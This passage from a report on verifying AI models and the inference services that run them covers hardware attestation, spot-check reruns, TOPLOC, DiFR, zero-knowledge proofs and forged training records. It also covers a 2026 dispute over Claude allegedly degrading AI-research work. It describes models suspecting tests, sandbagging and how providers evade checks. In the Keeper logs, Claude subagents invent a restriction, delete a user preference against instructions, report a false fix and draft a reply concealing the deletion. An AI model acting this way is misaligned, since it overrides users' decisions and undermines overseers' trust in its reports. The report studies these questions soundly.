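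Another problem is that AI auditors may take money from the companies they examine. Financial auditors do too, but they must follow licensing rules and can be sued for carelessness. AI auditors have few comparable obligations so far. METR has dealt with this by refusing payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models.

### The version tested and the version released

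In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had a rating of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous replies from two chatbots and vote for the better one. That put it in second place. The announcement's small print described the entry as an experimental chat version, which Meta had optimized for conversation. The version people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

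LMArena said Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy as expected, and published over 2,000 of the comparisons. The model's replies were long, cheerful and full of emojis, and voters evidently liked them. Meta's small print was accurate, but few readers would have understood from it that they could not get the highly ranked model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if nobody optimizes for the voters. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest score will then be too high by an average of

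$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(e_1,\dots,e_{27})\big] \approx 2.0\,\sigma.$$

With a typical error of 10 points, a company that reported only its best variant would gain about 20 points from luck.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later supported the suspicion that Meta had gone beyond this one ranking. He told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the Llama 4 results a little and used different models for different tests. He had left the company after disagreements about its direction, so his account calls for some caution, but it is consistent with the known facts about LMArena.

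People discovered the difference partly because Meta had published the weights, so they could run the released model themselves. Discovering such a difference is harder with a closed model. OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 with a score of 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. After o3's release in April 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured about 53% at medium effort. OpenAI had confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, and the two tests also used different amounts of computation. Without that confirmation, outsiders could not have told how much of the gap came from the model.

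Such differences usually arise because labs keep training a model while evaluators test it. A lab could freeze the final checkpoint and wait for the results, but each week of waiting costs revenue. It could also let the evaluators repeat a few tests on the public endpoint after release. Similar results would be moderately good evidence that nothing important had changed, though only technical proof could show that the weights were identical.

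### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently for an evaluator even when the evaluator has the right checkpoint. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well because it expects to be watched, its behavior reveals little about what it would do otherwise.

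A model's ability to detect tests could greatly weaken the evidence they provide. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and the model misbehaves in none. By the formula used for the ChatGPT logs, the rate of misbehavior is probably below 3/1,000, or 0.3%. But if the model would misbehave only in scenarios it did not classify as likely tests, and it classified 960 of them as likely tests, only the other 40 are informative. The limit then rises to 3/40, or 7.5%.

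This calculation is pessimistic. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing it, and may behave the same either way. A model that often suspects a test may also do so in real use, where the suspicion would make it behave better. The UK institute's figure therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything, but it does make good behavior in the tests less reassuring than it would be from a model that never considered that it might be being tested.

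Testers can make scenarios more realistic by building them from records of actual use, which only the lab has. They can also reduce the model's suspicion that it is being tested. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers found directions in the model's internal activity associated with recognizing artificial situations, and suppressed them with steering vectors. Some kinds of misbehavior became more common, which suggests that the model had behaved better because it suspected a test. An outside evaluator needs access to the model's internal activity to repeat this experiment, and most evaluators have tested models through an API.

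## Cryptographic and hardware proof of what was run

A lab can let customers and auditors check which weights produced a reply without revealing them. The methods differ in how much computation they need and in whom the user still has to trust, but nearly all start with a cryptographic commitment to the weights.

### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment is a short fingerprint of the weights that the lab publishes in advance. The lab runs the file of weights through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 256 bits. Changing one weight out of 70 billion gives a completely different fingerprint. The best known way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, so a lab that has published a fingerprint cannot later match it to different weights.

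A lab can also mix in a secret random number $s$ before hashing the weights $W$:

$$C = H(W, s).$$

This prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the contents. It matters a lot for a short system prompt but little for 70 billion weights, which nobody could guess.

Labs can commit to a model in pieces, so that they can later prove something about one piece without handling the rest. In a Merkle tree, the lab hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, which it publishes as the model's fingerprint. If a 140-gigabyte model is cut into 140,000 one-megabyte pieces, the lab can prove that a piece is part of the fingerprinted model by supplying 18 other hashes, which total 576 bytes.

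A fingerprint doesn't show what a server is running. It also "binds particular weights, not a marketing name" (Lim and Yong, 2026, *Seal, Then Sample*), so someone has to record which model the fingerprint belongs to, such as GPT-6 Astra, along with the tokenizer, the numerical precision and the rules for choosing tokens. An evaluator could then note the fingerprint of the checkpoint it tested before release, and customers could later ask for proof that the endpoint was using the same checkpoint.

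### Attestation

The proof of what was run that takes the least computation comes from hardware. Some processors and AI chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. This hardware can produce an attestation, which is a signed statement about what it is running. In some designs, the attestation covers the model as well as the software.

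1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it. The inference program then hashes the weights as it loads them. These hashes together are the measurement.
3. The user's device sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a statement containing that number, the measurement, and an encryption key that exists only inside the protected area.
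4. The user's device checks the signature against the maker's certificate and the measurement against a public list of approved versions. If both are in order, it encrypts the request with the key from the statement.

The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old statement, and the encryption key prevents it from showing the user one machine and answering from another. The second step is easy to get wrong. If the program loads the weights without hashing them, the signature covers the software but not the model. The public list also helps little unless outsiders can inspect the software behind each entry, so *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, the Berkeley study of model substitution, recommends open-source components and a way to distribute hashes of the weights.

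Two large companies already use attestation for AI services. Since 2024, Apple's devices have used servers called Private Cloud Compute for some requests that are too demanding for a phone. The device encrypts a request only for servers whose software measurement appears in a public log, which Apple can add to but cannot rewrite without detection. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can examine it. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models in a protected part of Google's cloud for some Pixel phone features.

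Apple and Google built these systems for privacy. They give users evidence that approved software is handling their data and that staff cannot read it, but not that the model is as good as advertised. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, written with the security firm Pattern Labs, describes a design with a similar aim, in which only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can decrypt data. It would protect customers' prompts and guard Claude's weights against theft. Customers could also use the same mechanism to check which weights produced a response, if the measurement included the weights and the lab had published their fingerprint.

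Attestation slows a server only slightly. The Berkeley team ran Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 chip with and without the protection. With a single user, speed fell from 117 tokens per second to 99, a loss of 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a provider works, it fell from 971 to 943, or 3%. The wait for the first token rose by 9% with a single user and 16% with 64 requests. A larger model spread over many chips could behave differently, because the chips would also have to encrypt the data they send one another.

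The main objection is that the user has to trust the chip maker's keys and engineering instead of the provider's honesty. Researchers with physical access to machines have broken the protection of some of this hardware. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop such attacks, and NVIDIA also lists sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes.

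That is a reasonable position if the threat is a hacker on the internet, but it is less reassuring if the suspect is the lab itself, because the lab or its cloud partner owns the building that houses the machines. Apple and Google also design the chips that sign statements about their own servers. Apple has an outside observer monitor part of its checks on new machines, which reduces this problem, but users still rely on Apple's design. Attestation therefore protects well against a reseller, a careless engineer or a small group of insiders, but less well against a determined company that controls its own hardware.

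### Rerunning a sample of replies

A checker who has a copy of the weights doesn't need special hardware. The provider keeps a record of its replies, and the checker reruns some of them and compares the results. A model writes a reply one token at a time, but the checker already has the whole reply and can run it through the model in one pass. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), this is often three to five times faster than writing the reply. Rechecking 1% of replies would then add roughly 0.2% to 0.3% to the provider's computing bill.

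A small random sample is enough to expose widespread cheating. If the checker reruns a share $c$ of replies and the provider has altered $k$ of them, the chance that no altered reply is among those checked is

$$(1-c)^k.$$

If spot checks cover 1% of replies and a provider has altered 500, its chance of escaping detection is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, assuming that every check of an altered reply catches the alteration. If only half of those checks do, the chance rises to $0.995^{500}$, or about 8%. Even with perfect checks, a provider that alters only 50 replies escapes 61% of the time, and one that alters a single reply to one journalist escapes 99% of the time. Spot checks are therefore suited to claims about a service as a whole, such as a claim that a lab has not moved its customers to a quantized copy.

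The provider must also commit to its records before it learns which replies the checker will pick. An earlier scheme called SVIP had the provider send a summary of the model's internal activity on request, after serving the reply. A provider could therefore serve customers a cheaper model and run the advertised one only to answer the checker. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) instead has the provider commit to a trace of the model's activity at every position in the text before the checker asks about any position. To pass, a provider then has to run the advertised model for nearly as long as an honest provider would.

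For closed models, it is hard to find someone to do the checking. A team inside the lab could help it catch its own faults but would not convince outsiders. Another option is a government institute that the lab trusts with a copy of the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a third arrangement, AFTUNE, in which the provider stores hashes of the values passing between blocks of the model. The customer then picks a block, and protected hardware recomputes it without revealing the weights. This adds between 14% and 83% overhead, according to *Committed SAE-Feature Traces*.

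### Why honest runs disagree

The checker's rerun may not match even if the provider was honest, because of the same rounding and batching effects that make replies vary at temperature 0. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the software splits long sums into blocks and combines the subtotals, and that batch size influences how it splits them. The checker usually has no record of which other requests were in the batch, and often could not lawfully see them.

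Deterministic inference removes this variation by fixing the order of operations whatever else the server is doing. The checker can then require an exact match, and a single different bit is evidence that something was wrong. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as deterministic if the same prompt, settings and starting random state always give bit-for-bit identical token scores. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, offer modes meant to meet this definition, but the team found that they don't always do so. Three of the four configurations tested matched in every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every category on Gemma 3 4B.

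One category of tests in *Vosti* matters especially for verification. It compares the scores a model computes while writing a reply with those it computes when reading the finished reply in one pass, which is faster. On Gemma, the best of the four configurations matched in only 192 of 384 cases, so a checker who used the faster method would often have accused an honest provider. The paper's own system, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. *Vosti* also proves mathematically that changes in scheduling, batching and stored work can't alter the system's scores, assuming that a few trusted parts, such as the compiler, work correctly. The system wrote tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but more slowly than either program's ordinary mode.

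*CoRun* (2026) uses a simpler method, padding the work so that it always has the same shape. For 32 prompts on each of three models, this method gave identical tokens and log probabilities whether a prompt ran alone or with 31 others, though each reply was at most eight tokens long. Labs also want determinism for other reasons, such as reproducing bugs and keeping reinforcement learning stable, and Qin and colleagues report that DeepSeek built it into the training software for its V4 model. But the order of operations generally stays the same only among chips of the same kind. Anthropic serves Claude on four kinds, so a checker would need hardware that matched the machine that produced each reply.

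### What TOPLOC and DiFR can detect

If an exact match is impossible, the checker has to decide how much difference to allow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the numbers inside the model instead of the words it produces. Rounding errors affect large numbers less than small ones, so the provider records only the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens. The provider then finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and stores its coefficients, which takes less space than storing each value with its position.

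A TOPLOC record takes up 258 bytes per 32 tokens. Storing the full last layer of Llama 3.1 70B for 100,000 conversations of 4,096 tokens would take 6.7 terabytes, while their TOPLOC records would take about 3.3 gigabytes. To check a reply, the verifier recomputes the layer and counts how many of the 128 values differ in scale. Honest runs on different chips and software differed in at most 28 values, and Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67. In all their tests, TOPLOC distinguished between different models, between different prompts, and between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic without error.

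Those changes were fairly large, however. The margin was small with 8-bit arithmetic, and Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning and minor prompt changes to be much harder to detect. TOPLOC also cannot show that the advertised model generated the text. A provider could generate the reply with a cheaper model, then run it through the advertised model once to produce a valid record. This could still save the provider money because models process existing text much faster than they generate new text.

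DiFR closes that gap by checking how each token was chosen. Software commonly picks a token by adding random noise $g_i$ to the score $\ell_i$ of every candidate, multiplied by the temperature $T$, and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. A checker who knows the seed can generate the same noise, so the choice is no longer random. If the checker would have picked token $\hat t$ and the provider returned $t$, the discrepancy is

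$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_t + T g_t).$$

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5 and get noise of 0.1 and 0.9 at a temperature of 1. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so an honest provider returns the second token. If a provider returns the first, its total is 0.3 below the highest. Rounding might change a score by a hundredth and alter the choice when two totals are almost equal, but it would rarely produce a gap that large. In the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs.

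The number of tokens a checker needs depends on what the provider has changed. The method detected 4-bit copies almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. A less drastic saving, storing only the model's working memory at 8-bit precision, usually took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. These changes are far smaller than those the output-only tests described earlier can reliably detect. The method also caught a simulated bug, resembling one that affected Claude in 2025, in which the software picked one token in 100 at random from the leading candidates. On one of the three models, though, the standard version of the test missed the subtlest changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, with a combination of different chips.

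The same team designed a second method, Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed copies of the model's internal values, much as TOPLOC does. It detected 4-bit copies of the model from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. But like TOPLOC, it can't rule out that a model needing less compute wrote the text.

| Method | What the provider supplies | What it detects | What can get past it |
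|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun with deterministic software | The seed and matching hardware | Any change in the recorded scores | Nothing in the replies checked, if the software is truly deterministic |
| TOPLOC | About 8 bytes per token | Another model, prompt or large change in precision | A cheap model that writes text for the real one to read |
| Token-DiFR | The seed and the rules for choosing tokens | 4-bit copies from 300 tokens, smaller changes from thousands | Very slight changes when hardware varies |
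| Activation-DiFR | Often under 1 byte per token, up to 30 in the hardest case | 4-bit copies from 2 tokens | The same trick as TOPLOC |

Customers of open models can use Token-DiFR today by requesting replies at temperature 0, which involves no random noise. A dishonest provider could pass this check by serving the right model only at temperature 0. Checking ordinary requests requires the provider to let customers set the seed, and checking closed models still requires access to the weights.

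### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a trusted chip or a checker who has the weights. The lab sends a file with the reply, and anyone can run a program that uses the file and the published commitment to confirm that the committed weights produce that reply. The file reveals nothing else about the weights.

It seems odd that someone could verify a huge computation without repeating it, but random checks make this possible. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying grids of numbers. If a lab claims that multiplying $W$ by $X$ gives $Y$, a checker can pick a random column of numbers $r$ and test whether

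$$Yr = W(Xr).$$

Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 grids directly takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this test takes about 50 million. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime near two billion, a false $Y$ has at most a one in two billion chance of passing.

A customer doesn't have $W$, so the lab has to prove that it used the committed weights in the test. Modern systems treat the weights as a polynomial. The lab reveals the polynomial's value at a random point, with evidence that the value fits the commitment. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a lab that had used other weights would almost certainly give the wrong value. For steps that aren't multiplication, the systems use tables. The revealed values leak a little information about the weights, so a zero-knowledge system masks these values with random numbers.

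The time needed to generate these proofs has fallen quickly. zkLLM, published in 2024, proved replies from models with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes each. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reported that zkLLM took 388 seconds on Llama 2 7B and produced a proof of only 183 kilobytes. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days, but that estimate assumed a separate proof for every token, and a proof of one pass over the finished text can cover them all. A June 2026 survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, still called these systems early-stage infrastructure. Proofs for larger models followed within months.

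On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype for provable inference. Anthropic demonstrated it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 401 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much work as ordinary inference. Later that month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a system that proves a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one chip, which is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the sequence. At public chip rental prices, the proof costs 6.4 cents.

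| System | Model | Proving speed | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | 388 seconds per inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Attestable, early test version | Gemma 4 31B | 53 to 77 tokens per second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | Advertised as zero-knowledge |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 tokens per second | 135 MiB | No |
| Lim and Yong's system | Llama 2 70B | 1,259 seconds for 5 of 163 parts | 4.3 MiB | No |
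| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401B | 111 tokens per second in batches | 18.8 MB | Yes |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because each system proves something different. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely continuation of up to 1,024 tokens of text. It does not check random sampling or detect whether the provider has cut a reply short. Sable covers a whole reply, including how the software sampled each token and why it stopped. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models. Attestable's figures are hard to assess because, as noze points out, its maker has not named its proof method. Independent measurements are still rare. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) repeated one reported test on a much smaller model, with 0.27 billion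 weights, and reached 89% of the reported speed.

Lim and Yong reduce the work of proving a model's computation by proving only part of it. Their system splits the model into parts, commits to the numbers that pass between them, then proves the first part, the last part and a few others chosen at random. In the Llama 2 70B test it chose 3 of the remaining 161, so a single false part among them had a 1.9% chance of being chosen. An auditor would need 37 independent audits of the same fault for an even chance of finding it, and 160 for a 95% chance. The random choice must also come from outside the provider. If the provider's own commitment determines the choice, the provider can keep changing the commitment until the choice misses the false part. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, so a provider could evade even a check that catches the fault 99% of the time after about 100 attempts,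 or a little over a second.

A provider could fully prove a random sample of its replies. Proving one reply in 1,000 at 70 to 95 times the usual cost would add 7% to 9.5% to the computing bill. A provider that altered 500 replies would then have a 61% chance of going undetected, and one that altered 5,000 would have about a 0.7% chance.

These proofs work on whole numbers, not the rounded decimals that models normally use, so the lab first has to convert the model into an exact integer version, which behaves a little differently. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The difference in quality can be small. On two standard tests, Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points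 of the originals. But Lim and Yong stress that a proof about the integer version is not evidence that the ordinary version ran earlier. The proof would apply to what customers received only if the lab served them the integer version.

Bugs in the software are another risk. FlashProve proved its protocol correct in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but only tested the code that implements it. None of these proofs is available to a customer whose provider refuses to take part. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of defenses for AI services, found that only one method of checking what a provider serves, the statistical comparison of replies, works without the provider's help.

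### Proving how a model was trained

Similar methods could support claims about a model's origin. The best-known is proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every so often and records which data and settings it used in between. A verifier later picks some segments, starts from the checkpoint $W_t$ at the beginning of each, repeats the training steps, and compares the result $\widehat{W}_{t+k}$ with the next saved checkpoint. The segment passes if

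$$\lVert \widehat{W}_{t+k} - W_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta.$$

The tolerance $\delta$ allows for rounding differences. Someone who had stolen only the final weights would have no checkpoints from earlier in training, and faking them was supposed to take at least as much computation as training the model. If Huawei had published fingerprints of Pangu's checkpoints during training, it could have used the checkpoints to answer the charge that it had copied Qwen. Storing 1,000 checkpoints of a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits would take 140 terabytes.

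Researchers soon found ways to forge this training history. In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker can start from stolen weights, invent a series of checkpoints leading up to them, and slightly alter the training data so that each checkpoint appears to result from training the one before. The forgery took less computation than honest training. A year later Congyu Fang and colleagues, including some of the inventors of proof-of-learning, published further attacks that exploited the tolerance. If the stolen weights are at a distance of 100 from a random starting point and the tolerance is 0.1, a forger can cover that distance in 1,000 steps so small that each passes with almost no training. A smaller tolerance would make this harder, but honest developers whose chips round differently would start to fail the check.

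Megha Srivastava and colleagues (2024) had the developer record how it rounded certain numbers, so that an auditor with a different kind of chip could reproduce the training exactly. This worked for GPT-2, a small model by current standards. Exact reproduction lets the auditor set the tolerance to zero, so a forger can no longer pass the check by taking tiny steps.

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud (2023) looked for traces of training that are hard to fake. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, the same effect that the training-order test uses to identify copied models. If a training record is accurate, each checkpoint should therefore do unusually well on the data listed just before it. Their checks detected all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. The checks could still miss a small amount of undisclosed training data, which may be enough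 to teach a model a hidden behavior.

Verifiers can also rerun or prove only a sample of the training steps. Du and colleagues mention VeriML, a system that does this so that a customer who pays for training can check the bill. The spot-check formula applies here too, so sampling would probably catch a developer that falsified many steps but would probably miss one that trained on a forbidden dataset for a single step out of 100,000.

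Zero-knowledge proofs of training would let a developer keep its data and weights private, but they remain practical only for small jobs. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one step of training an adapter of width 8 on 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours on one machine, plus nine minutes on four chips to combine the step proofs into one. A customer commissioning a small fine-tune might accept that. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimated, by adding up the times of separately measured operations, that proving one step would take 130.6 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens of text. At that speed, proving every step of a two-trillion-token training run would take one chip about 16,000 years.

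Even a perfect proof that the committed weights ran would not show how the lab had trained them to behave. If a lab trained a model to recommend the lab's own products a little too often, the fingerprint and every rechecked token would still match, the chip would sign its statement, and the zero-knowledge proof would verify, because the lab would be running the weights it committed to. A proof of training would reveal more, since it could tie the weights to particular data and rewards, but someone would still have to examine that data and predict its effect. OpenAI had complete records of how it trained the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but did not foresee that the new reward would make the model flatter people.

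## The dispute over whether Claude degrades AI research

In 2026, users accused Anthropic of deliberately making Claude do poor work for some customers, especially those using it for AI research. The company had disclosed a hidden limit in June and dropped it within two days. In November it announced a different limit, and later that month it denied a much broader accusation of sabotage.

### The hidden limits of June

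Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with a 319-page system card. Page 13 described a measure aimed at frontier language model development, such as building a pretraining pipeline or designing an AI chip. Unlike the company's interventions for biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wrote, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user." Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors or applying a small fine-tune. Some secondary accounts wrongly describe this as a silent fallback to a weaker model, which the card explicitly ruled out.

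Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to AI信息Gap's *马斯克发声！1100 万人围观 Claude「投毒」罗生门* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. The effect on those organizations might still have been significant. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have applied to at least 30% of their requests. AI companies probably send far more than the average customer, which would lower that percentage, but Anthropic did not publish a figure for them.

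People learned of the limits because Anthropic described them. Outsiders would have been unlikely to find them by testing. It takes about 10,000 random requests to have a 95% chance of including one from the affected 0.03%, and one mediocre answer would not have shown that the model was restricted. A tester who guessed the topic could have asked only about pretraining, but would have needed an unrestricted copy of Fable 5 to compare the answers against.

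AI researchers were furious. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that one of them, Ethan Caballero, called it the angriest reaction from the field he had ever seen. Most people expect a model to refuse some requests, but researchers were offended that Fable 5 would appear to cooperate with a paying customer while returning inferior work, and that these customers were often Anthropic's competitors. The company apologized the next day "for not getting the balance right" and removed the hidden limits. From then on, the app sent such requests to Opus 4.8 and displayed a notice each time. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that developers who use the API can get a refusal with the category "frontier_llm", and that Anthropic's documentation warns that harmless machine-learning work may trigger it.

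The episode gave later accusers a precedent, since Anthropic had been willing to weaken Claude's answers without telling the user. But the company published the measure on the day it took effect, which a company planning a lasting deception would be unlikely to do.

### A limit set in training

Anthropic tried another approach with Fable 5.2 in November. The company said in its launch post (quoted at length in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig 2026) that it had taken steps during training to limit the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. These include improving language model architectures and optimizing kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of the older Opus 5.5 in these areas. Anthropic said the training changes did not affect agentic coding, hardware development or traditional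 machine-learning research.

The post also makes a promise about inference: "We do not alter these capabilities as the model is being served to users". Read strictly, "these capabilities" means those Anthropic had left alone, so the promise does not cover kernels or architectures. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team later gave a broader assurance that the company does not degrade answers about AI research at serving time. The one disclosed exception is that requests on a few topics, such as kernels for certain unusual chips, go visibly to Opus 5.

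This limit is easier to defend than the one in June, because every customer gets the same model and can read beforehand what it does badly. Outsiders can also check part of the limit. Breunig points to a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that nobody would expect to beat it in general. But the benchmark does not show how Anthropic produced the low score.

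John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who later worked at Anthropic and is now at Thinking Machines, asked whether Anthropic had given the model less data about kernels and architectures or had added a training step at the end to weaken skills the model already had. He thought the second method could easily produce a model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, even if nobody intended it.

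Suppose a model can write a kernel that runs three times as fast as the standard one, and the lab rewards it for stopping at twice as fast. The model keeps the skill but learns when not to use it, and it may also hold back on related work that the lab never meant to limit. When another user guessed that Anthropic had simply trained the public version less, Arbus replied that this was basically right for Fable 5.2. Training a model less sounds more innocent than rewarding it for holding back, but AI信息Gap notes that Arbus did not say at which stage Anthropic had trained it less.

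### A confession and a rival's audit

The November dispute began on the 24th, when Pietro Schirano, who runs the design company MagicPath and once worked for Anthropic on contract, posted that Claude models used for research will "try to sabotage the work at every stage". Schirano also released a skill called DoNotSabotage that hands the work to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Neon. As evidence, Schirano wrote that Claude, when confronted, would admit a mistake but not explain it. Arbus asked for details, and the two continued in private.

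An admission like this is almost no evidence that Claude did anything wrong. As Breunig observes, a model will nearly always apologize to an annoyed user, even for a good decision, and anyone can confirm this by pretending to be angry about work that went well. If Claude apologizes about as often when it has done nothing wrong as when it has, the apology is not evidence of wrongdoing. Asking Claude can still produce leads. Matt Mireles, an AI entrepreneur, discovered that Claude had given a project a rule to stop training at 11 every night and had attributed the rule to him. Claude then confessed to making it up, but the confession adds little because Mireles could search the conversation for any such request.

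A developer who posts as Astropulse and makes the pixel art tool Retro Diffusion offered more substantial evidence. Astropulse had been skeptical of the accusation and tested it on their own project by asking Claude to write a training program for an image model. They told Claude not to freeze the part of the model that connects the picture to the text prompt. *Claude现在是赛博田柯宇* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, reports that Claude agreed and then froze it. The code also cut back the high-resolution examples and recalculated the numerical form of each caption four to six times per training step instead of storing the result once. After 24,000 steps, the model still drew blurry knights. After Gemini 4 Neon revised the code, the model drew recognizable knights within 4,000 steps.

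The faults in the code are good evidence of bad work because anyone with the code can see them. The comparison of the knights is weaker evidence. It covers one project with one run on each side, and Arbus objected that Neon had started from code that Claude had already written. Astropulse answered that Neon had worked in a fresh session without Claude's conversation. This does not fully answer the objection, because a second author usually improves on a first draft, and a fresh session of Claude might have done so too.

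Astropulse also had Gemini audit other projects and reported that the audit found "active decisions" to slow the tools down. Many developers did the same that weekend. Nobody knows the false-alarm rate of such an audit. If the prompt reveals what the user suspects, the model may well describe an ordinary mistake as a decision, and it cannot determine intent from the code in any case. A fairer test would mix files written by Claude, GPT and Gemini, remove the model names, and count how often the auditor reports sabotage in each group. If it flagged 40% of Claude's files and 38% of the others, the result would not be evidence that Claude in particular sabotages code.

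Astropulse then gave Arbus the session's identifier. AI信息Gap reports that Anthropic repeated the comparison overnight and that Claude still did slightly worse. Anthropic had reason to want a tie, so this result is fairly credible. The gap was also much smaller than the original pictures suggested, and it is what one would expect if Neon were simply better at this task. But the rerun is poor evidence against hidden interference, because a company that wanted to conceal a limit would switch it off for the test.

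虎嗅 describes another case, in which a Chinese researcher was using Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 on an industrial control project. When an experiment would not converge, the researcher found that Claude had inserted a coefficient that made the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) 100 times smaller, and had capped the score near that of the conventional method. This is the most suspicious of the reported faults, because the cap would hide any improvement over that method, but it rests on one person's account.

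### The logs from Keeper

Jake Kozloski, the founder of a dating service called Keeper, wrote that Claude had "silently added rules" to ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone, and had deliberately spoiled a model that estimated IQ. The accusation drew 3.8 million views. When people asked for proof, Keeper's engineers took passages from Claude's logs, internal messages and code reviews, and Neon arranged them into a timeline.

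On October 20, Keeper's machine-learning lead asked Claude to add several features to the matching model unless they made it worse. Claude agreed. An hour later, a planning subagent (a separate run of Claude that handles one part of a job) labeled one of the features a protected characteristic and left it out by default. Half an hour after that, another subagent extended the restriction to a preference that members had stated.

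On October 22, Claude told an engineer that the preference would stay. Within six hours, a reviewing subagent flagged it as a serious problem and wrote that a person should decide. The subagent in charge of repairs had instructions to leave design choices to the engineers, but it deleted the preference anyway, and Claude reported that a real fault had been fixed. When the lead asked on November 19 whether every preference was live, Claude drafted a reply that did not mention the deletion. By Kozloski's count, about 6.5% of the members who had stated a preference about appearance lost one entirely.

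Keeper has not published the full logs. An interested party chose the excerpts and a competitor's model put them in order, so the unpublished logs may include messages that make Claude look better. Still, the entries are dated and describe specific actions, and Anthropic could contradict them if they were false. They are decent evidence that Claude overrode an instruction and then gave its users a misleading account of what it had done.

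The Keeper case is poor evidence that Claude undermines AI research. The disputed features concerned race and skin tone, and a model trained to be careful about discrimination might invent a rule about them in any kind of software. Pearl notes that some users were uneasy about what Keeper was building, but that is a separate complaint, since Claude could have refused openly.

### "Overcaution" and the objections to it

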